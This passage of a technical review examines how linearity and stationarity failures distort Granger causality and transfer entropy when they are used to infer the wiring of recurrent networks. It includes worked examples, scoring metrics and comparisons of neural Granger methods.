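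Barnett and colleagues answered Stokes and Purdon along the same lines in 2017, describing Granger causality as a measure of directed information flow. In *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, Stokes and Purdon (2017) accepted that single-fit methods solve the estimation problem but asked how to interpret this flow. They expected researchers to read it as a mechanism in practice, regardless of what the theory allows. They also argued that a Granger value makes sense only alongside the fitted model, which many studies do not publish, and that a different model may give a different value.

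In *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018) called this last argument a misunderstanding. They see the VAR only as a tool for estimating information flow, much as a regression line can underlie a correlation without describing how the data arose. They classify Granger causality as directed functional connectivity. A researcher who wants effective connectivity can use dynamic causal modelling, which compares a few circuit models specified in advance. Granger analysis can explore data without such hypotheses.

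The Granger value does not depend on the receiver's own dynamics, which is mostly an advantage for someone studying a recurrent network. Unit 1's self-connection is a separate entry in W, so it should not alter the evidence for the connection from unit 2 to unit 1. Stokes and Purdon's request for the fitted model is still sensible, because in a linear network the model's coefficients give the signs and weights that F omits.

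Barrett and Barnett, leading advocates of the method, state that neither functional nor effective connectivity necessarily corresponds to anatomy. The mathematical guarantee is only that, under the five premises, F is zero exactly where the weight is zero.

### Different weights behind the same activity

When those premises don't hold, the activity may not determine the weights. In *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics*, Zhang (2025) trained a 200-unit network on a decision task with a delay, then trained "twins" to copy its activity unit by unit. The twins reproduced the activity and behaviour almost perfectly, but their weights varied and differed significantly from the original's. When Zhang disturbed the original and a twin in the same way, their activity diverged drastically.

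A method that uses only the normal activity can barely distinguish networks that produce nearly the same activity with different wiring, so it cannot recover the wiring of all of them correctly. Adding independent noise to every unit would help, because it would push the networks into states that the task alone never produces.

All the networks did share a low-rank pattern of connectivity that drove the activity relevant to the task. Disturbances aligned with this pattern had highly consistent effects across the networks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes a similar regularity in earlier research, where networks trained on the same task have widely differing weights but the same arrangement of fixed points (the states in which a network can rest). Researchers use the Jacobian at each fixed point to determine whether it is stable. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains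 harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a related problem in biological circuits, a finding that the mechanisms that keep a circuit working when its properties change also cause Granger analysis to fail.

Accurate prediction does not guarantee the right Jacobian either. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used a simulation of part of a zebrafish larva's visual system, with 36 units and known wiring. A language model wrote and refined programs to predict the units' activity. The best programs clearly outperformed standard forecasting methods, but their Jacobians differed from the true one, and they failed on a visual stimulus absent from the training data.

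The search recovered the signs and approximate sizes of the influences when Lueckmann and colleagues specified which connections existed. That is useful for someone who has a wiring diagram and wants to know how strong the connections are, but a Granger analysis of hidden units starts without a diagram.

### Scoring a recovered map

If the target is W and some of its entries are zero, a map can be scored by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of inferred links that are real connections, and recall is the share of real connections that the analysis finds. Both measures exclude the empty diagonal.

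Precision depends heavily on the fraction of possible connections that are real. Suppose a test detects 90% of real connections and wrongly reports a connection for 5% of unconnected pairs. A network of 100 units has 9,900 possible connections. If half are real, the test finds 4,455 of them and adds about 248 false ones, for a precision of 95%. If only 2% are real, the same test finds 178 of the 198 real connections and adds about 485 false ones, so precision falls to 27%.

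Sparse networks contain so many unconnected pairs that even a small error rate among them can produce more false connections than there are real ones. Overall accuracy hides this problem, because a map with no connections would still be correct for 98% of the pairs in the sparse network.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve does not show it either. The curve plots recall against the share of unconnected pairs wrongly reported as connected, for every threshold on F. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen connection has a higher F than a randomly chosen unconnected pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the area avoids having to choose a threshold, but the area does not depend on how common connections are. If the scores of connected and unconnected pairs follow normal distributions with equal variance, the test above has an area of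 0.98 in both networks.

A stricter threshold can raise precision, but it lowers recall. With the same bell curves, allowing errors in only 0.1% of unconnected pairs would raise precision in the sparse network to about 90%, but the analysis would find only 44% of the connections. For sparse networks, a precision-recall curve is more informative than the ROC curve.

Rank correlation measures how well the map orders the connections by strength. The analyst ranks all pairs by F and by the absolute size of their weights, since F has no sign, and correlates the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even an analysis without errors may score below 1, because F does not depend on the weight alone. If the target's noise has variance 1, a weight of 0.5 from a source whose unpredictable part has variance 4 gives an F of 0.69, while a weight of 0.8 from a source where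 that variance is 1 gives 0.49.

### When almost no weight is zero

Counting correctly inferred links is a poor test for most trained networks, because they have hardly any zero weights. If every pair of units has a non-zero weight, every inferred link is real, so even a random map has 100% precision. The area under the ROC curve is undefined, because there are no unconnected pairs to compare with the connected ones.

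Recall can still be measured, but it mostly reflects the length of the recording. Take a linear network of 100 units whose weights are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. Every unit receives noise of variance 1, and the analyst applies a Bonferroni correction. If the other units hardly help to predict each source, the analyst finds roughly 2% of the connections with 1,000 time steps, 40% with 10,000 and nearly 80% with 100,000. The missed connections are mainly those with the smallest weights, which may not matter much.

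One remedy is to treat weights below some cut-off as absent, but the score then depends on the cut-off. The map from 10,000 steps has a precision of roughly 80% if only weights larger than 0.05 count as connections. With a cut-off of 0.1, its precision falls to about 12%, because most of the links it contains now count as spurious. An analyst who chooses the cut-off after seeing the map can therefore strongly influence the score.

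It is better to hold a known set of weights at zero throughout training, so that precision and recall can be computed against a definite set of connections. For an ordinary dense network, the comparison should be of connection sizes. The VAR coefficients can be correlated with W, signs included, and F can be compared by rank with both the weights and the absolute Jacobian entries averaged over the states the network visited.

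## Linearity: what a linear model sees in a saturating network

The first of the five premises is that each unit's next value is a weighted sum of all the present values plus noise. This premise fails in a network of tanh units whenever the values are far from zero. Under one condition on the activity, saturation of any strength creates no false links, even where the fitted straight line misses the curve.

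### Why Gaussian activity keeps absent connections at zero

Take the network x(t+1) = W tanh(x(t)) + noise, in which every unit receives fresh noise and averages zero, and fit a VAR with one lag. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the units' present values, least squares gives the coefficient matrix

A = W K Σ⁻¹

The entry of K in row j and column k is the covariance of tanh xⱼ with xₖ. The noise drops out because it is uncorrelated with anything earlier. If tanh were a straight line with slope 1, K would equal Σ and A would equal W.

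Now suppose that the units' values are jointly Gaussian. We can split the value of any unit k into a multiple of unit j's value and a remainder r:

xₖ = (Σⱼₖ/Σⱼⱼ) xⱼ + r

The remainder is uncorrelated with xⱼ. For jointly Gaussian variables this makes it fully independent of xⱼ, and so of tanh xⱼ too. It therefore adds nothing to K, and the covariance of tanh xⱼ with xₖ is just dⱼΣⱼₖ, where dⱼ = cov(tanh xⱼ, xⱼ)/Σⱼⱼ depends on unit j alone. With the d values on the diagonal of a matrix D, K equals DΣ, and so

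A = W D Σ Σ⁻¹ = W D

The best linear fit is W with each column j multiplied by a factor dⱼ. This factor is the average slope of tanh over the values that unit j takes, which follows from integration by parts (Stein's identity). It lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.92 for a unit with a standard deviation of 0.3, 0.61 for a standard deviation of 1, and 0.25 for a standard deviation of 3.

A zero in W stays a zero in A, so a one-lag Granger analysis produces no spurious link. A real connection keeps its sign but looks weaker, especially if it comes from a strongly saturated unit.

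Simeon derives this result for recurrent networks, but signal engineers have used a version of it since Julian Bussgang's 1952 report. *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems* (Demir and Björnson, 2020) gives a proof for any function of a Gaussian signal, even one that keeps only the sign. A straight line captures 64% of the variance of that sign, and 93% of the variance of tanh for a unit with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining variance acts like extra noise in the target, which lowers F for real connections without creating false ones.

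The Gaussian condition never holds exactly in such a network. A weighted sum of tanh values is bounded, unlike a Gaussian variable, and adding independent noise cannot make the total Gaussian. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) mentions a more general form of this obstacle, that a stationary Gaussian autoregressive process is necessarily linear. The protection is therefore approximate, but it should be good when fresh noise makes up most of each unit's value, or when each unit sums many weak and nearly independent inputs.

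### Two-peaked activity and the sign-reading network

Training tends to produce the opposite kind of activity. The two-unit network that stores a choice rests at 1.915 or −1.915, so a histogram of either unit over many trials has two peaks with almost nothing between them.

The derivation needs the Gaussian assumption only to ensure that the average of xₖ for a given xⱼ lies on a straight line. Some other distributions also have this property. The survey *Identification of block-oriented nonlinear systems starting from linear approximations* (2016) lists the elliptically symmetric ones, whose density has elliptical contours like a Gaussian's but may have heavier tails. Two-peaked activity does not have this property. Suppose two units are always both near 2 or both near −2, equally often, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The average of the second unit is 0 when the first is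 0, and 1.93 when the first is 1, but only 2.00 when the first is 3.

With a single source, this would not matter much. *Bussgang revisited* (2024) gives a more general formula for the shrinkage factor that works for any input distribution. But Demir and Björnson point out that with several correlated non-Gaussian signals, the matrix KΣ⁻¹ is generally not diagonal, even if the function acts on each signal separately. The fitted matrix A then mixes the columns of W. If unit j drives unit i, a third unit k can get a coefficient in unit i's equation simply because its value helps correct the linear fit's error in approximating tanh xⱼ.

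A network of three units shows how large the effect can be. Unit Z holds a value drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2 for a long block of steps, then draws again. Units X and Y both read only its sign:

X(t+1) = sign Z(t)

Y(t+1) = sign Z(t) + e(t+1)

The noise e has variance 0.05. (A unit that applies tanh last and has an incoming weight of 5 behaves almost like this, since tanh(5) is 0.9999.) X and Y are not connected to each other. The calculation below ignores the rare steps at which Z changes.

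The best linear prediction of Z's sign from Z has a slope of 0.6. It predicts 0.6 when Z is 1 and 1.2 when Z is 2, but the sign is 1 in both cases. The variance of these errors is 0.1. Y's previous value also contains the sign, plus some noise, so including it reduces the unexplained variance from 0.1 to 0.033. Without X, the error variance for Y is 0.05 + 0.033 = 0.083. With X, which equals the sign exactly, it is 0.05. The Granger value from X to Y is ln(0.083/0.05) = 0.51, even though both models include Z and there is no connection from X to Y.

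The real connection from Z to Y gets a value of about zero, because X already provides all the information that Y receives from Z. The analysis therefore identifies X as the source instead of Z, even though X does not drive Y.

X has no noise of its own here, so the example also breaks the assumption of independent noise. But the curve alone can cause the error, because the false link from X to Y remains when X has its own noise, as strong as Y's. That link then has a value of 0.17, as does another false link from Y to X. The real links from Z to X and Y each have a value of only 0.06, so a stricter threshold would remove them before the false ones.

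Adding lags reduces the false value, but slowly. With ten lags and a noise-free X, it falls from 0.51 to 0.09, because averaging over Y's past removes much of Y's noise and so reveals the sign. Conditioning on the common driver Z, which removed the false links in the linear examples, fails here because the linear model can use only the linear part of the information in Z.

### Connections with no linear trace

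A linear model can also miss a connection completely. Suppose the target depends on the source x through tanh(|x|), and x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn independently at each step. The upward slope on one side cancels the downward slope on the other, so the shrinkage factor and F are both exactly zero. If the target's noise has variance 0.05, a predictor that used the true function would reduce the error variance from 0.135 to 0.05, giving an F of about 1.

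A single connection in a plain tanh network cannot behave like this, because tanh rises everywhere. Its average slope is positive, so under Gaussian activity every real connection has some linear effect.

Gated networks have no such protection. Suppose unit G is 1 or −1 at random and opens or closes a gate on unit C, whose value is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1:

h(t+1) = C(t) + noise if G(t) = 1, and noise alone if G(t) = −1

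With noise of variance 0.05 again, the best linear prediction of h is half of C, whatever G is. Its error variance is 0.30 with or without G, so the Granger value from G is zero. A predictor that multiplied G and C would reduce the error variance to 0.05, giving a Granger value of ln 6 = 1.79. The map shows no link from G to h, even though G controls whether C affects h. In a GRU or an LSTM, any connection that acts mainly through a gate can be missing from the map for the same reason.

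Replacing each straight line with a curve does not help. h averages zero whether the gate is open or closed, so no function of G alone predicts it. *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank, Shojaie and colleagues, 2018) makes this objection to additive models, which give each source a separate curve and add up the results. The objection also applies to large-scale nonlinear Granger causality, which *Constraint- and Score-Based Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery with Kernels* (2026) describes. That method fits flexible functions but adds the source's contribution to that of all the other signals. This allows an ordinary F test, but the method misses a source that only gates the others.

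### Transfer entropy and known activation functions

Transfer entropy drops the straight line altogether. Its basis is entropy, H, which measures how uncertain a value is and depends on its whole distribution:

T(j→i) = H(next value of i, given the past of all units except j) − H(next value of i, given the past of all units)

The entropy of a Gaussian variable is ½ ln(2πe × variance). For Gaussian signals, transfer entropy is the difference between two such entropies, which equals half the log ratio of the two error variances. F is the full log ratio, so it is twice the transfer entropy, and transfer entropy adds no information to the linear method.

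For non-Gaussian signals, Granger causality and transfer entropy can disagree completely. In the sign-reading network, the transfer entropy from X to Y is zero because Z's value determines its sign. The transfer entropy from G to h is above zero. Barnett and colleagues add that a non-zero Granger value implies a non-zero transfer entropy even for non-Gaussian signals, but the link from X to Y is a counterexample if the Granger value comes from a linear fit.

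Estimating entropies takes a lot of data. The direct method is to sort values into bins and count how often each combination occurs. *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (Barnett and Bossomaier, 2012) calculates how many extra parameters this involves for a pair of signals. With four bins per signal, the number is 36 for one lag and 12,096 for three. Conditioning on other units takes even more data. Ten units with only two bins each have 1,024 possible joint states, and 100 units have about 10³⁰, so practically no state would ever recur in a recording. Kernel and nearest-neighbour methods use the data more efficiently but rely on their own assumptions.

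Significance tests by shuffling can be expensive too: *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) cites one analysis that used 190,000 shuffles.

Barnett and Bossomaier also describe a method that needs much less computation when the form of the model is known. The analyst fits the model with and without the source and takes the average log-likelihood ratio per time step, which approaches the transfer entropy as the recording gets longer. Twice this estimate can then replace F in the chi-square test, with one degree of freedom for each parameter that the source adds.

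For a plain recurrent network, the form of the model is usually known. The equation x(t+1) = W tanh(x(t)) + noise is curved in x but perfectly linear in tanh x. An analyst can apply tanh to every trace, use the results as predictors of the next raw values, and run an ordinary regression. Each source adds one parameter, just as in a one-lag VAR, and the coefficients estimate W itself rather than a shrunken version. If every unit has its own noise and the other premises hold, the recovery guarantee returns. (Simeon reports that a related correction gave worse weights than ignoring the curve in partly recorded networks, because it amplified estimation errors.)

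If the network applies tanh last and the noise enters before it, the analyst can instead apply the inverse of tanh to the target. This works poorly near saturation, where a change in the trace from 0.995 to 0.999 corresponds to a change in the input to tanh from 3.0 to 3.8.

This is probably the best remedy for studying a plain artificial network, and it needs little more data than the linear method. It is less useful for a test whose results are meant to apply to brains, where nobody knows the activation function. It also doesn't work for gated networks, because no transformation of single traces turns a product into a sum.

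### Neural networks as predictors

Neural Granger causality learns the unknown function from the data. Tank and colleagues train a separate neural network to predict each target signal's next value from the past of all signals. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on the input weights, which are grouped by source. As the penalty rises, whole groups of weights drop to exactly zero, and the method infers a link to the target from each source that remains. The predictor can be a feedforward network or an LSTM.

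Tank and colleagues rejected a single network for all targets because its hidden units would serve several targets at once, making it hard to tell from the weights whether a source affects one target and not another. Separate networks avoid this problem, but a recurrent network with 100 hidden units then requires 100 trained predictors. *UnCLe* (2025) identifies this lack of shared parameters as a serious obstacle on large datasets. With ten hidden units per predictor, as in Tank and colleagues' simulations, the predictors' first layers alone have ten times as many weights as a VAR with the same lags.

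Their main simulation used Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere whose equations multiply neighbouring variables together. In the less chaotic setting, the feedforward version reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 with 500 time steps and 0.99 with 1,000, while the LSTM version reached 0.76 and 0.90. In the more chaotic setting, the LSTM version did slightly better than the feedforward version, with 0.96 against 0.92 at 1,000 steps.

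The extra flexibility can hurt accuracy when the data are linear. Khanna and Tan (2019), in *Economy Statistical Recurrent Units for Inferring Nonlinear Granger Causality*, simulated a linear process with ten signals. With 1,000 steps, Tank and colleagues' LSTM version scored 0.80 and the feedforward version scored 0.93. Khanna and Tan's predictor, a recurrent network with fewer trainable weights, scored 0.98. Network size reduced accuracy more. On five simulated gene networks with 100 genes, each with 46 recordings of 21 time points, no neural method scored above 0.67, and several scored close to chance. A trained network with 100 hidden units is as large, although an experimenter can record it for far longer.

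A broader comparison favours the neural methods. Yi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalCompass*, tested eleven methods on linear data and on Lorenz-96, both in clean form and with complications such as measurement error and hidden common causes. These are the averages for ten signals:

| Method | Area under ROC curve | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Linear VAR | 0.72 | 0.49 |
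| Tank and colleagues' feedforward network | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Tank and colleagues' LSTM | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| CUTS+ (a graph neural network) | 0.84 | 0.75 |

To find out why, Yi and colleagues removed the nonlinearity from the feedforward network. It remained competitive on linear data but did much worse on Lorenz-96, so the ability to fit nonlinear relationships does matter. Removing the sparsity penalty hurt performance on both kinds of data.

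The comparison makes these methods look better than they would in practice, because Yi and colleagues chose each method's settings by how well the result matched the true graph. They reached much the same conclusions with one fixed configuration per method, but they also used the true graphs to choose it. The neural methods were especially sensitive to their settings on linear data. Someone testing the method on a trained network could likewise tune it against W, but the score would then be weak evidence of how well the method works for a neuroscientist who doesn't have W.

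Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, return to a single joint predictor, one network trained to predict all signals from the past of all signals, but infer the links from its errors instead of its weights. To test a source, they set its past to zero, leave the trained network unchanged, and check whether the target's prediction gets worse. They repeat this with different hidden units randomly switched off (dropout), which gives distributions of the error with and without the source. One trained network is enough to test every pair, and the method needs no sparsity penalty.

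The method was tested on three-signal networks with the tanh(|x|) coupling that leaves no linear trace. With 1,000 steps, the area under the ROC curve was 1.00 when one signal drove two others and when two drove one, and 0.88 for a chain. These are averages over only three random datasets per structure, and the chain's standard deviation was 0.18. The method can clearly find connections that a VAR misses, but these results are weak evidence of how reliably it does so.

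The method's shortcut, masking, could cause errors in a multistable network. A Granger test measures how well the best predictor without the source would do, while masking measures how much one particular predictor relied on the source. In the sign-reading network, the joint predictor might rely on X because X is easier to use than the sign of Z, and masking X would then produce the same false link as the linear analysis. Masking also replaces a signal with zero, which is a rare value for a unit that rests at 1.915 or −1.915, so the predictor has had little training on it. Sultan and Ombao also tried hiding random signals during training, which should reduce both problems because the predictor learns to predict without them. In their simulations, dropout in the hidden layers alone was enough to recover the structure.

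Neither method has a standard threshold like the chi-square rule for a VAR. Hui, Liu and Song (2025), in *Deep learning based doubly robust test for Granger causality*, propose a neural test that supplies critical values. They designed it to handle many lags, for which older nonlinear tests need too much data.

### Checking a fitted linear model

An analyst who has already fitted a VAR can check with little extra work whether curvature is distorting the map, by comparing the residuals with transformed traces. Correlating the residuals with the original traces can't reveal the distortion, because least squares makes these correlations zero whether or not the model is right. Demir and Björnson stress that the curvature a straight-line fit misses is uncorrelated with the input but still depends on it.

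For each target, the analyst regresses the full model's residuals on the original predictors plus new columns, such as the squares or the tanh of all traces at the previous step. If the linear model is adequate, the share of variance explained multiplied by the number of steps roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per new column. In the sign-reading network with noise in both X and Y, adding three tanh columns explains 29% of the variance of Y's residuals. With 10,000 steps, the statistic is about 2,860, far above the 5% threshold of 7.8.

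Which couplings the model can detect depends on the choice of columns. Squares would reveal nothing in that network, because the error of the straight line changes sign with Z and a square does not. A square does reveal the tanh(|x|) coupling, which the tanh column misses. The gate appears only in the product of G and C. A network of 100 units has 4,950 such products, so an analyst with a short recording can test only some of them.

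A clean result does not prove that the links are real. When X has no noise, the full model predicts Y perfectly up to Y's own noise, and its residuals pass every test even though the link from X is false. It is therefore worth adding the new columns to both the full and the reduced model and computing F again. In the version with noise in both X and Y, adding tanh Z corrects the map (testing Z now means deleting both of its columns):

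| Direction | Real connection | Linear model | With tanh Z added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z→Y | yes | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Z→X | yes | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| X→Y | no | 0.17 | 0 |
| Y→X | no | 0.17 | 0 |

The correction removes the false links completely because a weighted sum of Z and tanh Z happens to equal the sign at all four values. A less suitable curve would shrink the false links but not remove them.

If X has no noise, using the right curve removes the false link from X to Y, but the value for the real connection from Z to Y stays near zero because X and the two Z columns contain the same information. Only the few steps just after Z changes could show whether Y's input comes from X or Z.

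## Stationarity: several stable states in one recording

A VAR fits one set of coefficients to every row of the table, so it can fail even on a linear network if the rows come from different conditions. The stationarity assumption is meant to rule out such a mix of conditions.

If the means, variances and lagged covariances of one long recording stay constant over time (time stationarity), the analyst can treat every step as another sample of the same process. Wollstadt, Martínez-Zarzuela and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Transfer Entropy Analysis of Non-Stationary Neural Time Series*, instead pooled brain recordings across repeated trials, so that the values at step 30 of every trial, for example, form one sample. The activity can then change during a trial, but at any given step all trials must follow the same probability distribution (ensemble stationarity).

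A network performing a task usually violates time stationarity. The state of the two-unit network that stores a choice climbs from 0 to about 1.9 within six steps of its input pulse. Networks that weigh noisy evidence drift toward a decision more slowly, and the variance across trials also grows because different trials drift in different directions. Later, a new input or a burst of noise can make the network jump to another stable state. *VARX Granger analysis* warns that a transient shared by several signals, even one at the edge of a recording, can act like a strong common drive and produce a spurious link.

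A transient that is the same in every trial is easy to remove by subtracting each unit's average over trials (the ensemble mean) at each step. Seth (2011), in *Granger Causal Connectivity Analysis*, recommends this for data with trials. The drawback is that the analysis then ignores the average response to the input. Shao, Logothetis and Besserve (2023), in *Information theoretic measures of causal influences during transient neural events*, prove that transfer entropy in a linear model depends only on the variation between trials, not on such fixed responses. If an experimenter gives unit 2 the same kick in every trial, a bigger kick causes a bigger response in unit 1 but leaves the transfer entropy unchanged.

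### Two unconnected units that follow the same choice

Subtracting the ensemble mean fails when the trials end in different stable states. Take two units, X and Y, with no connection between them. Both sit at +1 if the network has settled on the right-hand choice and at −1 if it has settled on the left, and each receives fresh noise of variance 1 at every step:

X(t) = s + e₁(t)

Y(t) = s + e₂(t)

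The value of s is +1 or −1, equally often, and stays the same throughout a trial.

Once s is known, X does not help predict Y. But a VAR fitted to all the trials together has to estimate s from past values, each of which is a noisy reading of s. With k readings, the best linear estimate of s has an error variance of 1/(k + 1). With one lag, Y's own past provides one reading, so the error variance in predicting Y is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. X's past provides a second reading, which lowers the error variance in predicting Y to 1 + 1/3 = 1.333. The Granger value is therefore ln(1.5/1.333) = 0.12 in both directions, although neither unit affects the other.

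Adding lags lowers the spurious Granger causality value only slowly. With ten lags, the reduced model uses 10 readings and the full model uses 20, but the value is still 0.04. The 5% threshold is about 0.0001 for 2,000 trials of 100 steps each. Including more units doesn't solve the problem either. With ten such units and one lag, the value for each pair is only 0.008, but all 90 possible links are spurious and far above the threshold.

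The ensemble mean is zero here because the two outcomes cancel, so subtracting it changes nothing. Subtracting a separate mean for each outcome leaves only the independent noise, and both false links disappear. Subtracting each trial's own average also works, although in short trials it introduces a slight negative correlation between a unit's values and its past.

Seth's toolbox includes two standard stationarity tests, the augmented Dickey-Fuller test and the KPSS test, but neither should detect this problem. They look for a signal that wanders without returning to a fixed level, and each trial in this example is steady noise around a constant. The pooled data also satisfy the formal definition of stationarity, with a mean of 0, a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 between any two different time points. But they are not ergodic, meaning that an average over one long trial does not equal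 an average over many trials. One could equally describe s as a driver missing from the table.

A single long recording with occasional jumps has the same problem. If s flips with a probability of 1% at each step, the recording is stationary and ergodic, but using one lag still gives a false value of 0.11. With unlimited lags the false value is still 0.04, because the past is never enough to be certain whether s has just flipped.

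Casile, Faghih and Brown (2021), in *Robust point-process Granger causality analysis in presence of exogenous temporal modulations*, measured similar errors in simulated neurons. They generated 100 random networks, each with four neurons and six connections, and simulated 40 trials of each. Outside input made each neuron's firing rate rise and fall at its own fixed time in the trial. A Granger method for spikes that did not account for this time course reported links for 26% of the unconnected pairs, at a threshold meant to allow 5%. When they gave each neuron a separate baseline for each part of the trial, the false-positive rate fell to 3.2%.

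They then multiplied all the firing rates in a trial by a common random factor, which plays much the same role as s. The baselines alone gave 8.5% false links, and adding a level for each trial reduced this to 3.5%. These error rates are low compared with those in the two-unit example, but the random factor only made a trial more or less active and did not move the network to a different stable state.

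### When the links change but the weights do not

Stable states can also differ in the Jacobian, the matrix of momentary sensitivities between units. As the two-unit network that stores a choice settles, each unit's sensitivity to the other shrinks from −1 to −0.083, although the weights stay at −1. With a little independent noise, the Granger value between them falls from about 0.69 to 0.007. A VAR fitted near the start is unstable because differences between the units are still doubling. The MVGC toolbox's single-fit method assumes a stationary process, so it does not apply there.

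Removing the mean for each state does not correct for a change in sensitivity. Suppose unit A feeds unit B with a sensitivity of 1 in the first state and practically 0 in the second, where A is saturated. Unit C does not feed B at all, but its fluctuations have a correlation of 0.8 with A's in the first state and none in the second. The fluctuations of A and C are independent from step to step and have the same variance as B's noise. After removing the means, a one-lag analysis gives these values:

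| Direction | First state | Second state | Both states pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0.31 | 0 | 0.11 |
| C→B | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Pooling data from both states creates a link from C to B that neither state contains. When A moves together with C, the network is probably in the first state, where A affects B. C therefore carries information about how strongly A affects B, and a linear model can use some of that information by giving C its own coefficient.

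The Gaussian argument from the section on linearity shows when this happens. Within state s, the fitted matrix is W Dₛ, where the diagonal matrix Dₛ holds the average slopes. If Σₛ is the covariance matrix in that state, the fit to the pooled data is

A = W · average(Dₛ Σₛ) · average(Σₛ)⁻¹

This simplifies to W times a diagonal matrix if either the slopes or the covariances are the same in every state. If both differ, the columns of W generally mix, and connections that don't exist can have nonzero coefficients.

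Pooling can also hide a connection. *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (2020) opens with an example in which one link has a coefficient of 0.8 in one regime and −0.8 in the other. If the regimes are equally common and otherwise alike, the pooled coefficient is zero. If the source and the noise each have variance 1, either regime alone would give a Granger value of 0.49. A direct weight in a plain tanh network can't reverse its effect in this way, but this can happen in an LSTM, where a unit that opens another unit's output gate raises the second unit's output if the second unit's cell state is positive and lowers it if the cell state is negative.

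*Dynamic Effective Connectivity of Inter-Areal Brain Circuits* (Battaglia, Witt and colleagues, 2012) showed that the inferred direction of influence depended on the network's state. The paper simulated two or three brain areas, each made of thousands of spiking neurons, with equally strong connections in both directions. When the coupling was weak, two areas settled into rhythms that were out of phase, and transfer entropy was significant in only one direction. A second stable state had the opposite phase relation and the opposite direction of influence, and a brief, well-timed pulse could switch the network between the two. When the coupling was strong, the analysis found influence in both directions.

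Each one-way map is missing a real connection, so an analyst who wants the wiring should record every stable state and combine the maps. Averaging the data first would obscure the differences between states that make combining the maps useful. The combined map also includes the false links from each state, so combining tends to raise recall but lower precision.

### Short windows pooled over trials

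If the activity changes gradually, the analyst can cut the trials into short windows and fit a separate VAR to each window. The MVGC toolbox's *MVGC non-stationarity demo* does this for two signals with a rising trend and a coupling that varies as a sine wave. It combines the same window from ten trials, which the toolbox calls "vertical" regression. Shao and colleagues fit a new VAR at every time step, using only the variation across trials.

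The cost is data. Each unit's equation has Np coefficients, for N units and p lags, while a window of w steps provides only w − p usable rows per trial, since the first p steps serve only as predictors. Ten rows per coefficient is a reasonable minimum, and it requires 10Np/(w − p) trials:

| Units | Lags | Trials for a 10-step window | Trials for a 20-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
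| 10 | 5 | 100 | 34 |
| 100 | 1 | 112 | 53 |
| 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 334 |

The count in the last row is hard to reach in an animal experiment but trivial to reach with an artificial network. These counts assume that the data rows add new information, which may not be true of smoothed or nearly noiseless traces. They are also only enough to fit the model, and detecting weak connections takes many more data rows.

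*Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* adds that short windows leave few residuals for checking the fit, and that the choice of window length and overlap is partly subjective. The analyst can also pool transfer entropy over trials, but this takes a lot of computation. Wollstadt and colleagues estimated that their analysis of 15 people in one condition would take 8,200 hours on ordinary processors. Graphics processors made it about 50 times faster.

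Analyzing the recording in short windows does not remove differences between trials. In the example of X and Y, the false Granger causality value with one lag is 0.12 no matter how short the window is, because every window contains trials from both stable states.

### Models with changing coefficients

A single model can also let its coefficients change over time. Adaptive algorithms adjust the coefficients after every step according to the latest prediction error. Other methods use the Kalman filter, with the coefficients as the hidden state. Both approaches suit slow drift. The estimates depend strongly on a tuning parameter that sets the speed of adjustment, and *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* argues that choosing it ad hoc rules out proper statistical tests. Maximum likelihood can estimate the corresponding settings for the Kalman filter from the data.

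Abrupt jumps are harder for these methods. If the algorithm reduces the weight of old data by 2% per step, data from the previous state still have 36% of the total weight fifty steps after a jump. The estimates then describe a mixture of the two states.

A regime-switching model fits a multistable network better. It contains several VARs and a hidden label that determines which VAR applies at each step. The label changes with fixed probabilities. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) uses data of this kind as a test case, with three regimes that each last about 20 steps and have their own means and weights. *Identifying Nonstationary Causal Structures with High-Order Markov Switching Models* (2024) covers models with more than one lag. For X and Y, two regimes with means of +1 and −1 and no coefficients between the units would describe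 the data exactly.

The analyst has to choose the number of regimes, and each one adds a full set of coefficients. Three regimes for 100 units with one lag need 30,000 coefficients. The model also poorly describes transitions between stable states, during which the sensitivities change at every step.

A simpler option with an artificial network is to start it in one stable state, add noise too weak to dislodge it, and record for as long as necessary. This gives a long stationary recording with a nearly constant Jacobian, and it can be repeated for every known stable state. This method misses any connection that matters only while the decision is forming, so windows are still useful for that phase.

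### Sorting trials by outcome

Separating left-choice from right-choice trials is the obvious way to handle the stable states of a two-choice network, but it can create spurious links between units. Many units jointly determine the choice, so selecting trials by choice makes those units statistically dependent, even if they were independent before.

Suppose X and Y are pure noise of variance 1 with no connection, and the network chooses right if X at one step plus Y at the next step is positive. If X is low in a right-choice trial, Y must be high, or the network would have chosen left. The two values therefore have a correlation of −0.47 in these trials, and the Granger value from X to Y at that step is 0.25. The value from Y to X is zero, so the false link has a clear direction. Subtracting outcome means from the pooled trials produces the same link, since it also compares trials only with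 others that had the same outcome.

The effect is weaker when the choice depends on many values. If the network adds up both units over ten steps and chooses by the sign of the total, the false value at the last step is 0.03 with nine lags. That still passes a 5% threshold with 1,000 selected trials.

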